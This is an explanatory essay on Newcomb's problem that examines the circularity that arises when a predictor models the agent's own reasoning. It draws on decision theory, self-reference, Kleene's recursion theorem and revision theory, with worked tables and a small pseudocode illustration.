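# Newcomb's problem when the predictor models the agent's own reasoning: circularity and self-consistent choice

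## What is circular about Newcomb's problem?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a Predictor with an excellent record predicted the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows these rules but not the prediction, and nothing the agent does now will change what the boxes contain.

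Most of the debate concerns which act is rational, but a further difficulty arises if the Predictor forecasts the choice by modelling the agent's reasoning. Anything that enters the reasoning then also enters the forecast, including any argument about Newcomb's problem the agent has read and any thought the agent has about the Predictor. The choice depends on what the agent believes about the prediction, and the prediction depends on the choice, so it is hard to see where the reasoning could start.

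The physicist William Newcomb stated the problem in 1960 but never published it, according to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010). Benford, who worked with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard of the problem from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). In 1969 Nozick published the article that made it famous, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". He returned to it in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*).

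In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner handed his *Scientific American* column to Nozick to reply to readers, who had sent more than 650 pages of letters about an earlier column on the problem. Of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one-boxing, 37 favoured two-boxing, and five proposed some way of cheating. The other 17 readers rejected the set-up. Thirteen thought its conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four thought that assuming such a Predictor leads to a logical contradiction.

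### Two arguments and two theories

Four outcomes are possible.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing (box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent one-boxes** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent two-boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dominance argument compares the entries within each column. The opaque box already either contains the money or is empty. If it contains the money, two-boxing brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing brings $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

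The expected-value argument for one-boxing relies on the Predictor's accuracy. If an agent one-boxes, the Predictor will almost certainly have foreseen it, and the agent will leave with $1,000,000. An agent who two-boxes will almost certainly leave with $1,000.

Each argument has a general theory behind it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that would be the best news. It goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in whose theory, as a *Preface to this edition* (2016) published by Cambridge University Press explains, the value of an act is an average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by the agent's degree of belief in getting it conditional on performing the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding constant whatever the act cannot influence. The probabilities still depend on the option,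 but the dependence has to be causal and not "merely evidential", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. (A later rival, functional decision theory or FDT, has the agent choose as if setting the output of a decision function that the Predictor evaluates too.)

EDT favours one-boxing even if the Predictor is far less accurate than in the story. Let p be the probability that the forecast is right, the same for either act, and suppose that the agent values money in proportion to its amount. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000p, and two-boxing is worth 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. One-boxing is worth more when p exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. Many of Gardner's correspondents did this sum and saw no further problem. At the 95% accuracy that Slezak (2005) uses in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*,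 one-boxing is worth $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000. If the accuracy differs between the two acts, EDT still favours one-boxing as long as the probability of a full box is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends two-boxing however accurate the predictor is. Let q be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. The act cannot influence the contents, so q is the same for both acts. One-boxing is therefore worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, which is larger for every q.

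Nozick defended the dominance argument with a story about heredity. A man knows that one of two people was his father. One of them died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also makes people inclined toward scholarship. The man would be slightly happier as an academic than as a baseball player, but choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene, so he opts for baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the man's choice of career does not affect who his father was. Setting dominance aside therefore requires that the act influence the state, not just correlate with it. But Nozick concedes that a clear case cannot by itself settle an unclear one. Anyone who offers the parallel needs to explain why Newcomb's problem seems so much less clear, and the difference may matter.

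Wolpert and Benford argue that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what the agent controls. In the one-boxer's game, the agent sets the probability of each choice, and the Predictor sets the probability of each prediction given that choice. In the two-boxer's game, the Predictor sets the probability of each prediction, and the agent then sets the probability of each choice, which is the same for every prediction. Each game has an obvious best move. Wolpert and Benford prove that the agent and the Predictor cannot play both games at once, because setting one pair of probabilities freely restricts the other. The proof explains why each camp finds its own answer so obvious. It doesn't settle which game the story describes, and the story's wording gives little help.

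### What the Predictor looks at

Nozick said little about the Predictor's method, and it is easy to slide from one kind of Predictor to another without noticing.

The agent may know the Predictor only by its track record. Leslie (1991) imagines having played twenty thousand times, often deciding at the last moment and as randomly as he could. Each time, a note in the opaque box, signed "Professor Laplace", correctly stated what he had done. He cannot tell from this record how the professor works. In less extreme cases, the Predictor might need only statistics about the agent's past behaviour, in which case the agent's present thoughts about the problem play no part in the forecast.

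A Predictor can do more by simulating the agent's final choice. In the version Gardner printed, a being from another planet measures the state of the agent's brain before predicting. One can imagine it simulating the brain up to the moment of choice and reading off the result. Such a Predictor must run the simulation to the end, but it need not understand any of the reasoning it reproduces. Some readers hoped it would stop early, so they planned to settle on one-boxing while it was watching and then switch to both boxes at the last minute. Nozick commented that they underestimated the Predictor. Tossing a coin would not help either, because under his rules the Predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to rely on a random event.

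The question of circularity arises when the Predictor also models what the agent will read and infer. In another group of letters, readers said they would take both boxes if the prediction came before they had even considered the problem, since their deliberations could then have no effect on it. This is a good reason to think that the deliberations do not *cause* the prediction, but no reason to think that the prediction left them out. A Predictor that foresees which arguments will reach the agent, and how the agent will respond to them, has allowed for the deliberation before it begins.

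Many readers turned this into an objection to two-boxing. They pointed out that anyone convinced by the dominance argument will find the box empty, because the Predictor foresaw that conviction. Nozick thought this too simple. Two-boxers already expect to find only $1,000 and still hold that taking both boxes is best. A Predictor that models arguments therefore does not refute the dominance argument, though it does make the box's contents depend partly on that argument.

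### Three places to look for a circle

Newcomb's problem does not require backward causation. Some people think it is circular because the choice seems to cause the earlier filling of the box, and several of Gardner's correspondents thought that a working Predictor might force us to accept backward causation. But an earlier state of the agent's brain can cause both the prediction and the later choice, just as a drop in air pressure moves the barometer and brings the storm. Wolpert and Benford add that Nozick asked only for highly accurate predictions, not certain ones, to rule out backward causation.

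Slezak rejects the common-cause picture. He argues that the relevant brain state is the one at the moment of decision, which is simply the decision itself and cannot cause an earlier prediction. If the predictor scans an earlier state instead, the agent might deviate between the scan and the decision. This objection shows that a scan does not *guarantee* a correct forecast. But a forecast can be reliable without being caused by the event it forecasts. It only needs evidence from which the event follows often enough, which for EDT means slightly more than half the time.

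The definition of the situation is also circular. The agent has to believe that the Predictor has forecast how many boxes the agent will take in these circumstances, and the circumstances include that belief. In *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, Maitzen and Wilson (2003) conclude that nobody can understand the problem, let alone solve it.

Justifying a choice is circular even for someone who finds the problem's description clear. The agent wants to know whether the box is full. That depends on what the Predictor expected, and a Predictor that models reasoning expected whatever the agent's reasoning leads to. So the agent must know where its own reasoning leads, which is what it was trying to settle. In thinking about the Predictor, the agent is indirectly thinking about itself. Slezak draws the problem as a game tree and observes that the branches for the Predictor's move are copies of the choice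 the agent faces.

Yet in the standard problem both theories reach a verdict without this circularity. CDT recommends two-boxing for every q, so the agent needs no opinion about what the box contains. The only probabilities EDT uses are those of a full box given each act, so the agent doesn't need to predict which act it will perform. Self-reference causes trouble only when the agent's choice varies with what it expects of the prediction.

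### When the agent can see the prediction

The simplest way to make the choice vary is to make the second box transparent too. In the standard problem, the agent cannot learn the prediction before choosing. With two transparent boxes, the agent can see whether the second box is full, which means the Predictor expected one-boxing, or empty, which means it expected two-boxing.

An agent in this position has a response rule, which specifies what it does for each prediction it might learn of or expect. If f is the rule and g is a prediction, then f(g) is what the agent does in response to g. A prediction is a fixed point of the rule if f(g) = g, meaning that it comes true after the agent has reacted to it. With two possible predictions and two possible acts, there are four deterministic rules.

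| Response rule | Act if the box is full | Act if the box is empty | Fixed points | Payoff when the prediction is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | one-box | one-box | one: "one-box" | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | two-box | two-box | one: "two-box" | $1,000 |
| One-box only if the box is full | one-box | two-box | two: "one-box" and "two-box" | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| One-box only if the box is empty | two-box | one-box | none | no true prediction exists |

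An agent that makes the same choice whatever it sees in the box is easy to predict. Followers of CDT belong in the second row. Followers of EDT do too, because once the agent has seen what is in the box, taking the extra $1,000 is no longer bad news about anything. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz found that many of the one-boxers in one of his undergraduate classes did not follow EDT here. After some discussion, they agreed that their reasoning also supports one-boxing when both boxes are transparent. They were thinking about the advantage of having committed to one-boxing, which puts them in the first row.

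An agent that one-boxes if the box is full and two-boxes if it is empty makes either prediction come true, so the circle is self-confirming. The aim of predicting accurately therefore doesn't determine whether the Predictor should fill the box.

The circularity is self-defeating for the contrary agent, which one-boxes only if the box is empty. If the Predictor fills the box, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If the Predictor leaves it empty, the agent takes only that box and gets nothing. The prediction is wrong in both cases, and knowing more about the agent would not improve it.

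Both circles have close relatives in logic. The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", is not true if we suppose it true and true if we suppose it not true, so neither value is stable, just as neither prediction is stable for the contrary agent. The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", is consistent with either value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) uses the pair to show that self-reference alone does not produce a paradox. This matters for Slezak's diagnosis, which derives a liar-like contradiction from the premises that the Predictor predicts whatever I choose and that I choose the opposite of whatever it predicts. The derivation is valid, but the second premise describes only the contrary agent. Newcomb's problem does not require anyone to choose that way, and the contradiction disappears under the other three response rules.

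These cases can arise even when the box is opaque. An agent that knows how the Predictor works and can carry out the same calculation may be able to compute the prediction without seeing it, in which case the prediction counts as revealed. An agent that can only guess the prediction may still let the guess influence its choice. Its response rule then maps expected predictions to acts, and a fixed point is a belief about the prediction that is accurate once the agent holds it.

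The situation refers to itself, so it remains to be shown that these rules describe anything. If they do, the contrary agent raises the questions of whether the circle has a solution and whether a Predictor that models everything could exist alongside such an agent. Where there are two solutions, something other than accuracy must select one, and the agent stands to gain or lose $999,000 depending on which. An agent that knows all this about itself may be tempted to expect the million, one-box because of that expectation, and so make it true. Whether it is rational to rely on a belief whose only support is that holding it would make it accurate cannot be settled by counting fixed points.

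## Does the circle leave the problem without a meaning?

Maitzen and Wilson claim that the story of the boxes never fully specifies the agent's situation, so the trouble starts before anyone weighs the arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing. If they are right, asking which response rule the agent follows is pointless, because there is no definite situation to respond to.

### The regress

Their argument goes through three descriptions of the agent's circumstances. In C1, the agent faces the two boxes but does not believe that the contents of the opaque box depend on a prediction. It should obviously take both, since it has no reason to leave $1,000 behind. C1 cannot be Newcomb's problem, because in Newcomb's problem the agent does believe that the contents depend on a prediction. Even if two-boxing is the right answer to Newcomb's problem, it is not obviously right, as it is in C1.

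In C2, the agent faces the boxes and has the missing belief, which is that the Predictor has predicted how many boxes the agent will take. Maitzen and Wilson then ask which circumstances this prediction is about. They cannot be C1, where the choice is trivial, so they must be circumstances in which the agent believes that there is a prediction of how many boxes it will take. But this answer also ends with "how many boxes it will take", so the same question arises again.

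Perhaps "how many boxes you will take" just stands for a number, as in C3. There the agent believes that the Predictor has predicted two-boxing, infers that the opaque box is empty, and takes both boxes because the $1,000 is the only money on offer. C3 is trivial too. Maitzen and Wilson conclude that the phrase either amounts to "two boxes", which turns C2 into C3, or abbreviates a longer phrase that contains the same words again. A full description would then be infinitely long, so nobody could understand it. This argument doesn't depend on the Predictor's reliability, its method or the sums of money.

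These two readings leave out the ordinary one. If a bookmaker has written down how many goals a match will produce, we understand what the bookmaker did without knowing the number, and that description is not short for a longer one. We can read C2 the same way. A convinced two-boxer will come to believe that the Predictor expected two-boxing, and so will end up in C3. But the agent reaches this belief by reasoning about C2. The belief is not part of what C2 means, so the triviality of C3 does not make C2 trivial.

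The question "in which circumstances?" also has a short answer, "these ones". Maitzen and Wilson reject that answer because "these" refers to the circumstances they want specified. But we can often understand a self-reference without being able to expand it fully. We can count the words in "This sentence has five words" and see that it is true. If we replace "this sentence" with a quotation of the sentence, the quotation contains "this sentence" again, and so on forever. Similarly, a road sign might read "Most drivers who read this sign slow down". The circumstances it describes include the sign itself, but a researcher could use a speed camera to test whether it is true.

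Maitzen and Wilson consider the related objection that people seem to understand the idea of an omniscient God who foresees our actions, even though believing it leads to the same regress, since God must foresee what we do given that we believe in God's foresight. They reply that they do not claim to understand the idea, and that philosophers have disputed whether omniscience is coherent at all. This reply works against an omniscient being, but the Predictor need not be omniscient. A waiter may guess what a regular customer will order while the customer knows that the waiter is guessing. This situation has the same structure as C2, and neither the waiter nor the customer finds it hard to understand.

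Maitzen and Wilson also accept that a similar regress makes the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma incomprehensible. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. According to Maitzen and Wilson, a rational player cooperates only if they believe the other player will, so the payoffs depend on what each player believes about the other's beliefs, and so on without end. They exempt the repeated game, where a player can start by cooperating and then copy the opponent's last move without believing anything about the opponent. Their conclusion about the one-shot game is hard to accept, because experimenters have run such games for decades with volunteers who can follow the instructions.

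### A finite program that uses its own text

The recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, also shows that self-reference doesn't require an infinitely long text. Let G be any computable procedure that takes a program's text and a further input x. The theorem implies that there is a finite program e such that running e on x gives the same result as running G on e's own text and x. In symbols, e(x) = G(e, x). A programmer can therefore include "take my own text" as a step in a program.

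To prove this, for any program p, let s(p) be the program that runs p with p's own text as its first input, so that s(p)(x) = p(p, x). Let d be the program that takes p and x, works out the text of s(p), and computes G(s(p), x). Let e be s(d). Then e(x) = d(d, x) = G(s(d), x) = G(e, x). Each of these programs has a finite text, and none contains a complete copy of itself.

The following sketch applies this to Newcomb's problem. The agent reads a scene that includes the Predictor's code.

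```
SCENE:
    "You face two boxes. PREDICTOR has run your program
     on this whole text. The code of PREDICTOR is below."

PREDICTOR(agent, scene):
    answer = agent(scene)
    if answer is "one-box": put $1,000,000 in the opaque box
    otherwise: leave the opaque box empty

AGENT(scene):
    if scene describes a predictor that runs my program
       on this same scene: return "one-box"
    otherwise: return "two-box"
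```

The Predictor runs the agent's program on the scene. The program recognises the description, returns "one-box" and stops, so the Predictor fills the box. Later, the agent reads the same scene and one-boxes, as predicted. If we change "one-box" to "two-box" in the agent's program, the box stays empty and the forecast is again correct. The question "In which circumstances?" has a definite answer here, because SCENE gives the circumstances in three lines plus the Predictor's code. Maitzen and Wilson's argument was about the length of the description, and this description is finite whether or not the program understands what it reads.

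A different agent, one that tries to find out what is in the box by running PREDICTOR on itself, does produce an endless regress. PREDICTOR runs the agent, which runs PREDICTOR, and neither ever returns an answer. This limits which agents such a Predictor can forecast, but both programs still have finite texts that anyone can read, even though the computation never ends.

### The regress in probabilities

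Maitzen and Wilson discuss the objection that leaving out prediction might avoid the regress. On this proposal, the agent only needs to accept four conditional probabilities: the opaque box is likely to be full and unlikely to be empty if the agent one-boxes, and the reverse if it two-boxes. A gene that causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke would create the same conflict between principles without any Predictor.

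They reply, first, that these probabilities are puzzling for an agent who also believes that its choice does not influence the box, and that the Predictor makes them believable. They point out that some people drawn to one-boxing are not tempted to give up smoking in the gene case. The philosopher Terence Horgan, a committed one-boxer, recommends giving up only if the gene affects what smokers choose "when confronted with the present decision problem". Maitzen and Wilson find their regress in that phrase too. But the phrase works like the road sign. We could test Horgan's supposition by putting the problem to smokers with and without the gene and counting their answers.

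Their second reply concerns the probability of a full box given one-boxing. This is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of one-boxing. If the agent is certain not to one-box, this means dividing by zero, and the conditional probability has no value. Maitzen and Wilson argue that a rational agent will give one-boxing zero probability unless it accepts the conditional probabilities that favour one-boxing. But it can accept those only if they have values, which requires giving one-boxing a probability above zero. They regard this as another infinite regress.

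The circle consists of two conditions, each of which requires the other, so it is consistent for both to hold or for neither to hold. If the agent gives one-boxing zero probability, the probability of a full box given one-boxing is undefined, and the agent takes both boxes. Suppose instead that the agent gives one-boxing a probability of 1%. If the Predictor is 95% reliable, the probability that the agent one-boxes and finds a full box is 0.0095. Dividing by 0.01 gives 0.95, and EDT recommends one-boxing. The division works for any probability of one-boxing above zero.

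The probabilistic version shows that there are two self-consistent states of belief, not that the problem is meaningless. The regress appears only if the agent has to establish one condition before adopting the other, which probability theory does not require. An agent who is still deliberating will normally be in the second state, because it has not yet ruled out either act. Even in the first state, conditional probabilities can still have values in the versions of probability theory developed by Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi, which treat them as basic and allow the condition to have probability zero.

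### Liar or truth-teller?

Slezak agrees that the regress is only a symptom. In his view, the circularity behind it is perfectly intelligible, and Maitzen and Wilson draw the wrong lesson from the liar sentence. They suggest that the sentence looks meaningful but may express nothing, and that Newcomb's problem is similar. Slezak answers that the liar sentence is paradoxical precisely because it is meaningful, since a meaningless string of words could not be both true and false. His complaint about Newcomb's problem is that it is contradictory. (Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, also draws on the analogy between self-reference in language and in choice, but uses principles about truth as a guide to principles of rationality.)

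According to Slezak, Newcomb's problem is a Prisoner's Dilemma that the agent plays against itself. The Predictor's move is only the agent's own decision, reflected in what he calls a "reversing mirror". The appearance of an opponent hides the self-reference and produces a cognitive illusion. He compares the Predictor, which thwarts all our choices, to Descartes' demon, which thwarts all our beliefs.

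But one-boxers and two-boxers both almost always find what they expected, so the Predictor does not reverse anything. It thwarts only the wish to take both boxes and find the opaque one full. That wish requires a false prediction, which is unlikely if the Predictor is reliable, but wanting something unlikely is not contradictory.

The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", is a better comparison, since it can be consistently called true or false. When the prediction is hidden, the agent cannot read it and do the opposite, so there is a matching prediction for whichever act it chooses.

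Maitzen and Wilson could accept this comparison and still object. Logicians call the truth-teller ungrounded because asking what would make it true only leads back to the same sentence, and perhaps an ungrounded sentence doesn't state anything either. In the standard Newcomb problem, however, the prediction is grounded in facts about the agent, because followers of CDT and EDT can decide without first settling what the Predictor expected. Only an agent whose choice depends on its guess about the prediction is in the truth-teller's position. We can still describe that agent's situation exactly, even if it leaves the choice open.

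Slezak's proposal for an experiment also counts against the charge of contradiction. He cites Benjamin Libet's work on the readiness potential, a change in the brain's electrical activity that begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding to move. Scalp electrodes could detect this change and trigger a computer to fill the box or leave it empty before the person is aware of having chosen. This may be too optimistic, since Libet's recordings showed only that a movement was coming, not which of two options a person would pick. But if any apparatus could put people in the situation that Newcomb's problem describes, as Slezak thinks this one could, then the description cannot be contradictory.

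Slezak places two other philosophers in what he calls the "no-box" camp, which holds that neither answer is right. One of them, Roy Sorensen, attributed the problem to instability in a 1987 article. Raleigh, in *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*, calls an act stable if its expected utility is still the highest given that the agent performs it. An agent with no stable act seems to face a dilemma. But by causal decision theory, two-boxing is stable in the standard Newcomb problem, because an agent that two-boxes should think the opaque box is probably empty, and leaving the $1,000 behind would only make the agent poorer. Raleigh notes that Sorensen himself suggested a way out of instability: a rational agent can refuse to accept that the instability applies to them. In Newcomb's problem, this would mean doubting that the Predictor's record extends to one's own case, which fits poorly with the evidence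 in the story.

Graham Priest, in *Rational Dilemmas* (2002), argues that the agent ought to take one box and also ought to take both. Maitzen and Wilson, by contrast, think the problem contains too little to determine any answer. Priest's conclusion requires that the problem make sense, since a meaningless situation could not oblige anyone to do anything. The two obligations conflict only for someone who accepts both the evidential and the causal principle, and most participants in the debate reject one of them.

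Burgess, in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, defends the problem against Maitzen and Wilson, Slezak, and Priest. He compares it to the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers you a fortune if you intend tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, and pays whether or not you drink it. He argues that in both cases you can have a reason to intend something without having a reason to do it. Slezak had already objected, in response to an earlier paper by Burgess, that a reliable Predictor would foresee it if you were going to commit to one choice and then make another. That is a good reason not to rely on switching, but the objection presupposes that we understand what the Predictor is forecasting.

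### Two games or one?

Wolpert and Benford make a more modest criticism. They call Newcomb's question "not properly posed" because the story doesn't specify which of their two games the agent is playing, so on their view the problem has two meanings.

Their proof uses only elementary probability. Suppose that the Predictor is right 90% of the time whichever act the agent performs, and that the agent two-boxes half the time. The agent then two-boxes in 90% of the cases where the Predictor predicted two-boxing, but in only 10% of the cases where it predicted one-boxing. So the choice varies with the prediction, although the two-boxer's game assumes that it doesn't. In general, if the Predictor's accuracy is α and both acts have nonzero probability, the choice is independent of the prediction only if α² = (1 − α)². This requires α = 1/2, which is no better than a coin toss. This is why Wolpert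 and Benford call perfect prediction a red herring.

The proof has one exception, an agent certain to perform one particular act. This agent makes the same choice whatever the prediction, and the Predictor can still be accurate. Wolpert and Benford reply that in this case the agent, by choosing an act, also determines how likely each prediction is, whereas in the two-boxer's game only the Predictor controls that.

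However, they use only two variables, the choice and the prediction, and the story suggests a third, the kind of agent who is choosing. Imagine 500 firm one-boxers and 500 firm two-boxers, and a Predictor that judges each person's character correctly 95% of the time. All 500 one-boxers take only the opaque box, though 475 find it full and 25 find it empty. All 500 two-boxers likewise take both boxes, whatever the Predictor predicted. The choice is therefore independent of the prediction within each group, as two-boxers assume, but across the whole population the prediction is a reliable guide to the choice, as one-boxers assume.

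This model specifies every probability, and the two sides still disagree. The one-boxers end up far richer on average, which defenders of one-boxing will regard as decisive. Defenders of two-boxing will reply that each of the 500 one-boxers gave up $1,000, whether the box was full or empty. They disagree about whether to compare people across the groups or to compare the acts open to one person once the box's contents are fixed. Wolpert and Benford are right that we must not let the agent and the Predictor each set their own probabilities freely, but correcting that mistake does not tell us which comparison matters.

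They also deliberately avoid the concept of causation, so time plays no part in their proof. It applies equally well if the Predictor "predicts" after the choice, or even watches the agent choose and then fills the box. They think this makes the rival assumptions clearer, because a two-boxer would have to suppose that he can hide his choice from the observer. But if the Predictor fills the box after watching, the choice causes the contents, and CDT itself recommends one-boxing. Two-boxers base their argument on the difference between that situation and Newcomb's, but the proof treats the two as the same.

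### A circular definition of "rational"

Maitzen and Wilson also discuss a referee's objection that game theory is circular throughout. A player is rational if they choose the strategy with the highest expected payoff, assuming the other player is rational, and the other player's rationality is defined the same way. Maitzen and Wilson answer that, as a definition, this is "fatally uninformative", because nobody could understand it without already knowing what "rational" means.

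The revision theory of definitions, which Anil Gupta developed with Nuel Belnap, shows how a circular definition can be informative. Gupta explains in *Finite Circular Definitions* that such a definition provides a rule for revising any guess about what a term applies to, though it doesn't directly specify what the term applies to. We start with a guess, use the definition to work out what the term would apply to if the guess were right, take the result as a new guess, and repeat. Some guesses eventually recur, and whatever is true under all the recurring guesses counts as true without qualification.

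One of Gupta's examples works like the membership rules of a club. Ann is a member if at least one of Ann and Bob is a member, and Bob is a member if neither of them is. If we guess that nobody belongs, the rules make Bob the only member. If Bob belongs, they make Ann the only member, and if Ann belongs, she remains the only member. Every other starting guess also leads to Ann alone, so the definition settles who belongs even though it is circular.

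Gupta credits André Chapuis with applying this method to rational choice in certain games. A review of Gupta's book *Truth, Meaning, Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists the rational moves in a game, along with truth, as things we can define only by such conditional constraints. In the two-player definition that Bruni (2018) sets out in *Course notes on finite games and rational choice*, an act is rational if it is the best reply to a rational act by the other player. A guess names one act for each player, and revising it replaces each act with the best reply to the other player's act in the guess.

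We can model Newcomb's problem as a game in which the Predictor scores one point for a correct prediction and none for a wrong one. The Predictor's best reply to one-boxing is to fill the box, and its best reply to two-boxing is to leave it empty. The agent's best reply to either move is to two-box, which brings $1,000 more than one-boxing.

| Initial guess | After one revision | After two revisions |
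|---|---|---|
| one-box, full | two-box, full | two-box, empty |
| one-box, empty | two-box, full | two-box, empty |
| two-box, full | two-box, empty | two-box, empty |
| two-box, empty | two-box, empty | two-box, empty |

All four guesses lead to two-boxing and an empty box within two revisions, and stay there. This rebuts the charge that a circular definition of "rational" has no content, because the verdict does not depend on the starting guess. It is not an independent argument for two-boxing, though. Finding a "best reply" means comparing the agent's acts while holding the Predictor's move fixed, as CDT does, so a follower of EDT would reject the definition from the start.

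In *A rational way of playing*, Bruni and Sillari (2018) extend the method to games in which a player can have more than one best reply. For two players, they prove that a property defined by revision corresponds exactly to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which requires each strategy to remain a best reply even if the other player occasionally makes a mistake.

Revision does not always lead to a verdict. If the agent cares only about proving the Predictor wrong, an initial guess of one-boxing and a full box leads to two-boxing and a full box, then two-boxing and an empty box, then one-boxing and an empty box, and then back to the initial guess. All four guesses recur, so neither act counts as rational without qualification. If the agent instead wants to prove the Predictor right, the two guesses in which the prediction matches the act stay unchanged under revision, and the two mismatched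 guesses alternate forever, so again neither act counts as rational without qualification. Yet in both games the definition determines exactly which guess follows from which, so its failure to select an act does not come from a lack of meaning.

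## Can a predictor foresee everything the agent thinks and reads?

A Predictor that models an agent's reasoning also has to allow for whatever might change that reasoning, such as an essay about Newcomb's problem. Imagine 100 people about to face the boxes. Left to themselves, 30 would one-box and 70 would two-box. Before choosing, they all read an essay in favour of one-boxing, which persuades 60 of the 70 to one-box instead. For simplicity, suppose the Predictor's only possible mistake is leaving the essay out of its model.

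| | Nobody reads the essay | Predictor ignored the essay | Predictor foresaw the essay's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30 who one-box anyway** | $1,000,000 each | $1,000,000 each | $1,000,000 each |
| **60 whom the essay persuades** | $1,000 each | $0 each | $1,000,000 each |
| **10 who two-box regardless** | $1,000 each | $1,000 each | $1,000 each |
| **Average** | $300,700 | $300,100 | $900,100 |

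If the Predictor ignored the essay, it expected the 60 to two-box and left their boxes empty. They then turn down the $1,000 and get nothing, so the group would have been slightly better off without the essay. If the Predictor foresaw that the essay would persuade them, each of the 60 gets the million.

This doesn't have to be likely for the essay to be worth reading. Let m be the probability that the Predictor allowed for it. A persuaded reader can expect 1,000,000m on average, against the $1,000 they would have had without the essay, so they gain if m is above 0.001. They may also have good evidence about m. A Predictor that ignored the essay would be right about only 40 of these 100 readers. If its record with people who have read the same essay is 95%, it must have been allowing for the essay or for something closely tied to its effect. A fine record with people who never saw the essay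 wouldn't show this. (It is a separate question whether the essay gives anyone a good reason to one-box, since every reader would still get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.)

### Adding to the reading list

Handing out a rebuttal as well would not confuse the Predictor. Suppose the rebuttal wins back 40 of the 60 people the essay persuaded. A Predictor that has modelled both texts fills 50 boxes, and the average falls to $500,500. A reply to the rebuttal would change the numbers again, but it would not make any forecast wrong, and neither would any later text. Each reader eventually stops reading and takes one box or two, and the Predictor only has to predict that choice correctly. It can do so by giving its model of the reader all the texts in the same order and seeing what the model does.

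The agent may also read texts about the Predictor. In 2005 the computer scientist Aaronson offered a new argument for one-boxing in a blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, and a commenter imagined it becoming famous. The commenter wrote that the Predictor's job would then get easier, because it would only have to check whether a person knew the argument and accepted it. But if everyone accepted it, the Predictor would fill every opaque box, and then it would obviously be best to take both boxes. The agent might come across this second argument too. A Predictor that checks only for acceptance of the famous argument will misjudge people who go on to accept the second one, while a Predictor that models them fully will leave their opaque boxes empty.

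The harder problem is that almost anything might affect the choice. Aaronson describes an agent who gets annoyed with the Predictor, remembers a patronising counsellor at summer camp, counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and one-boxes because 27 is odd. Aaronson infers that anyone who can reliably forecast the choice can forecast everything else about the agent, because the agent could make the choice depend on any of it. The same commenter replied that the Predictor needs to forecast only the choice, not the agent's feelings, so modelling a small part of the brain might be enough.

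Aaronson's point holds for the worst case, because no shortcut will work for every possible agent. To predict the letter-counter, for example, the Predictor needs the memory of the camp. But the commenter is right about many ordinary people. For 40 of the 100 readers, the Predictor only needs to know that they have firm views. The Predictor also has to know what the agent will read, which depends on the world outside the agent's head. If someone leaves out a pamphlet that the Predictor didn't expect, a persuadable reader gets nothing, as in the middle column of the table. Aaronson accepts this and supposes that his Predictor also simulates the agent's whole environment.

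### An agent that knows what the predictor knows

None of these readers could find out what the Predictor expected. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considered a contrary agent, someone who can work out the forecast and wants to defy it. He was writing about the limits of psychology, not Newcomb's problem.

His proof needs three conditions. The agent must choose rationally from at least two options. It must want to falsify the forecast more than it cares about any other difference between the options. It must also know what data the predictor has and be able to work out what they imply before choosing. Suppose the data imply that the agent will perform a certain act. The agent derives the same forecast and does something else, so the forecast is false. The data must therefore either contain a falsehood or imply no forecast of the act.

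Scriven claims that the predictor can't protect a forecast by keeping it secret, because the agent can do the predictor's calculation without hearing the result. Secrecy is the usual remedy when announcing a forecast would spoil it, but Scriven holds that in this case the prediction can't be made at all.

One objection is that a person about whom we knew everything would *have* to do what we predicted. Scriven answers with an experiment. Someone guesses aloud whether the subject will turn his head left or right, and the subject turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an omniscient psychologist would have predicted. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, yet the subject has defied them all. This is good evidence that people can defy a forecast they have heard, but it doesn't show that they could have calculated the forecast.

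An agent that knows the forecast and cares only about money takes both boxes either way, so it is easy to predict, unlike Scriven's contrary agent. To defy a forecast of two-boxing, an agent has to turn down the $1,000 in the transparent box, so it must value proving the Predictor wrong at more than that, as some people probably would.

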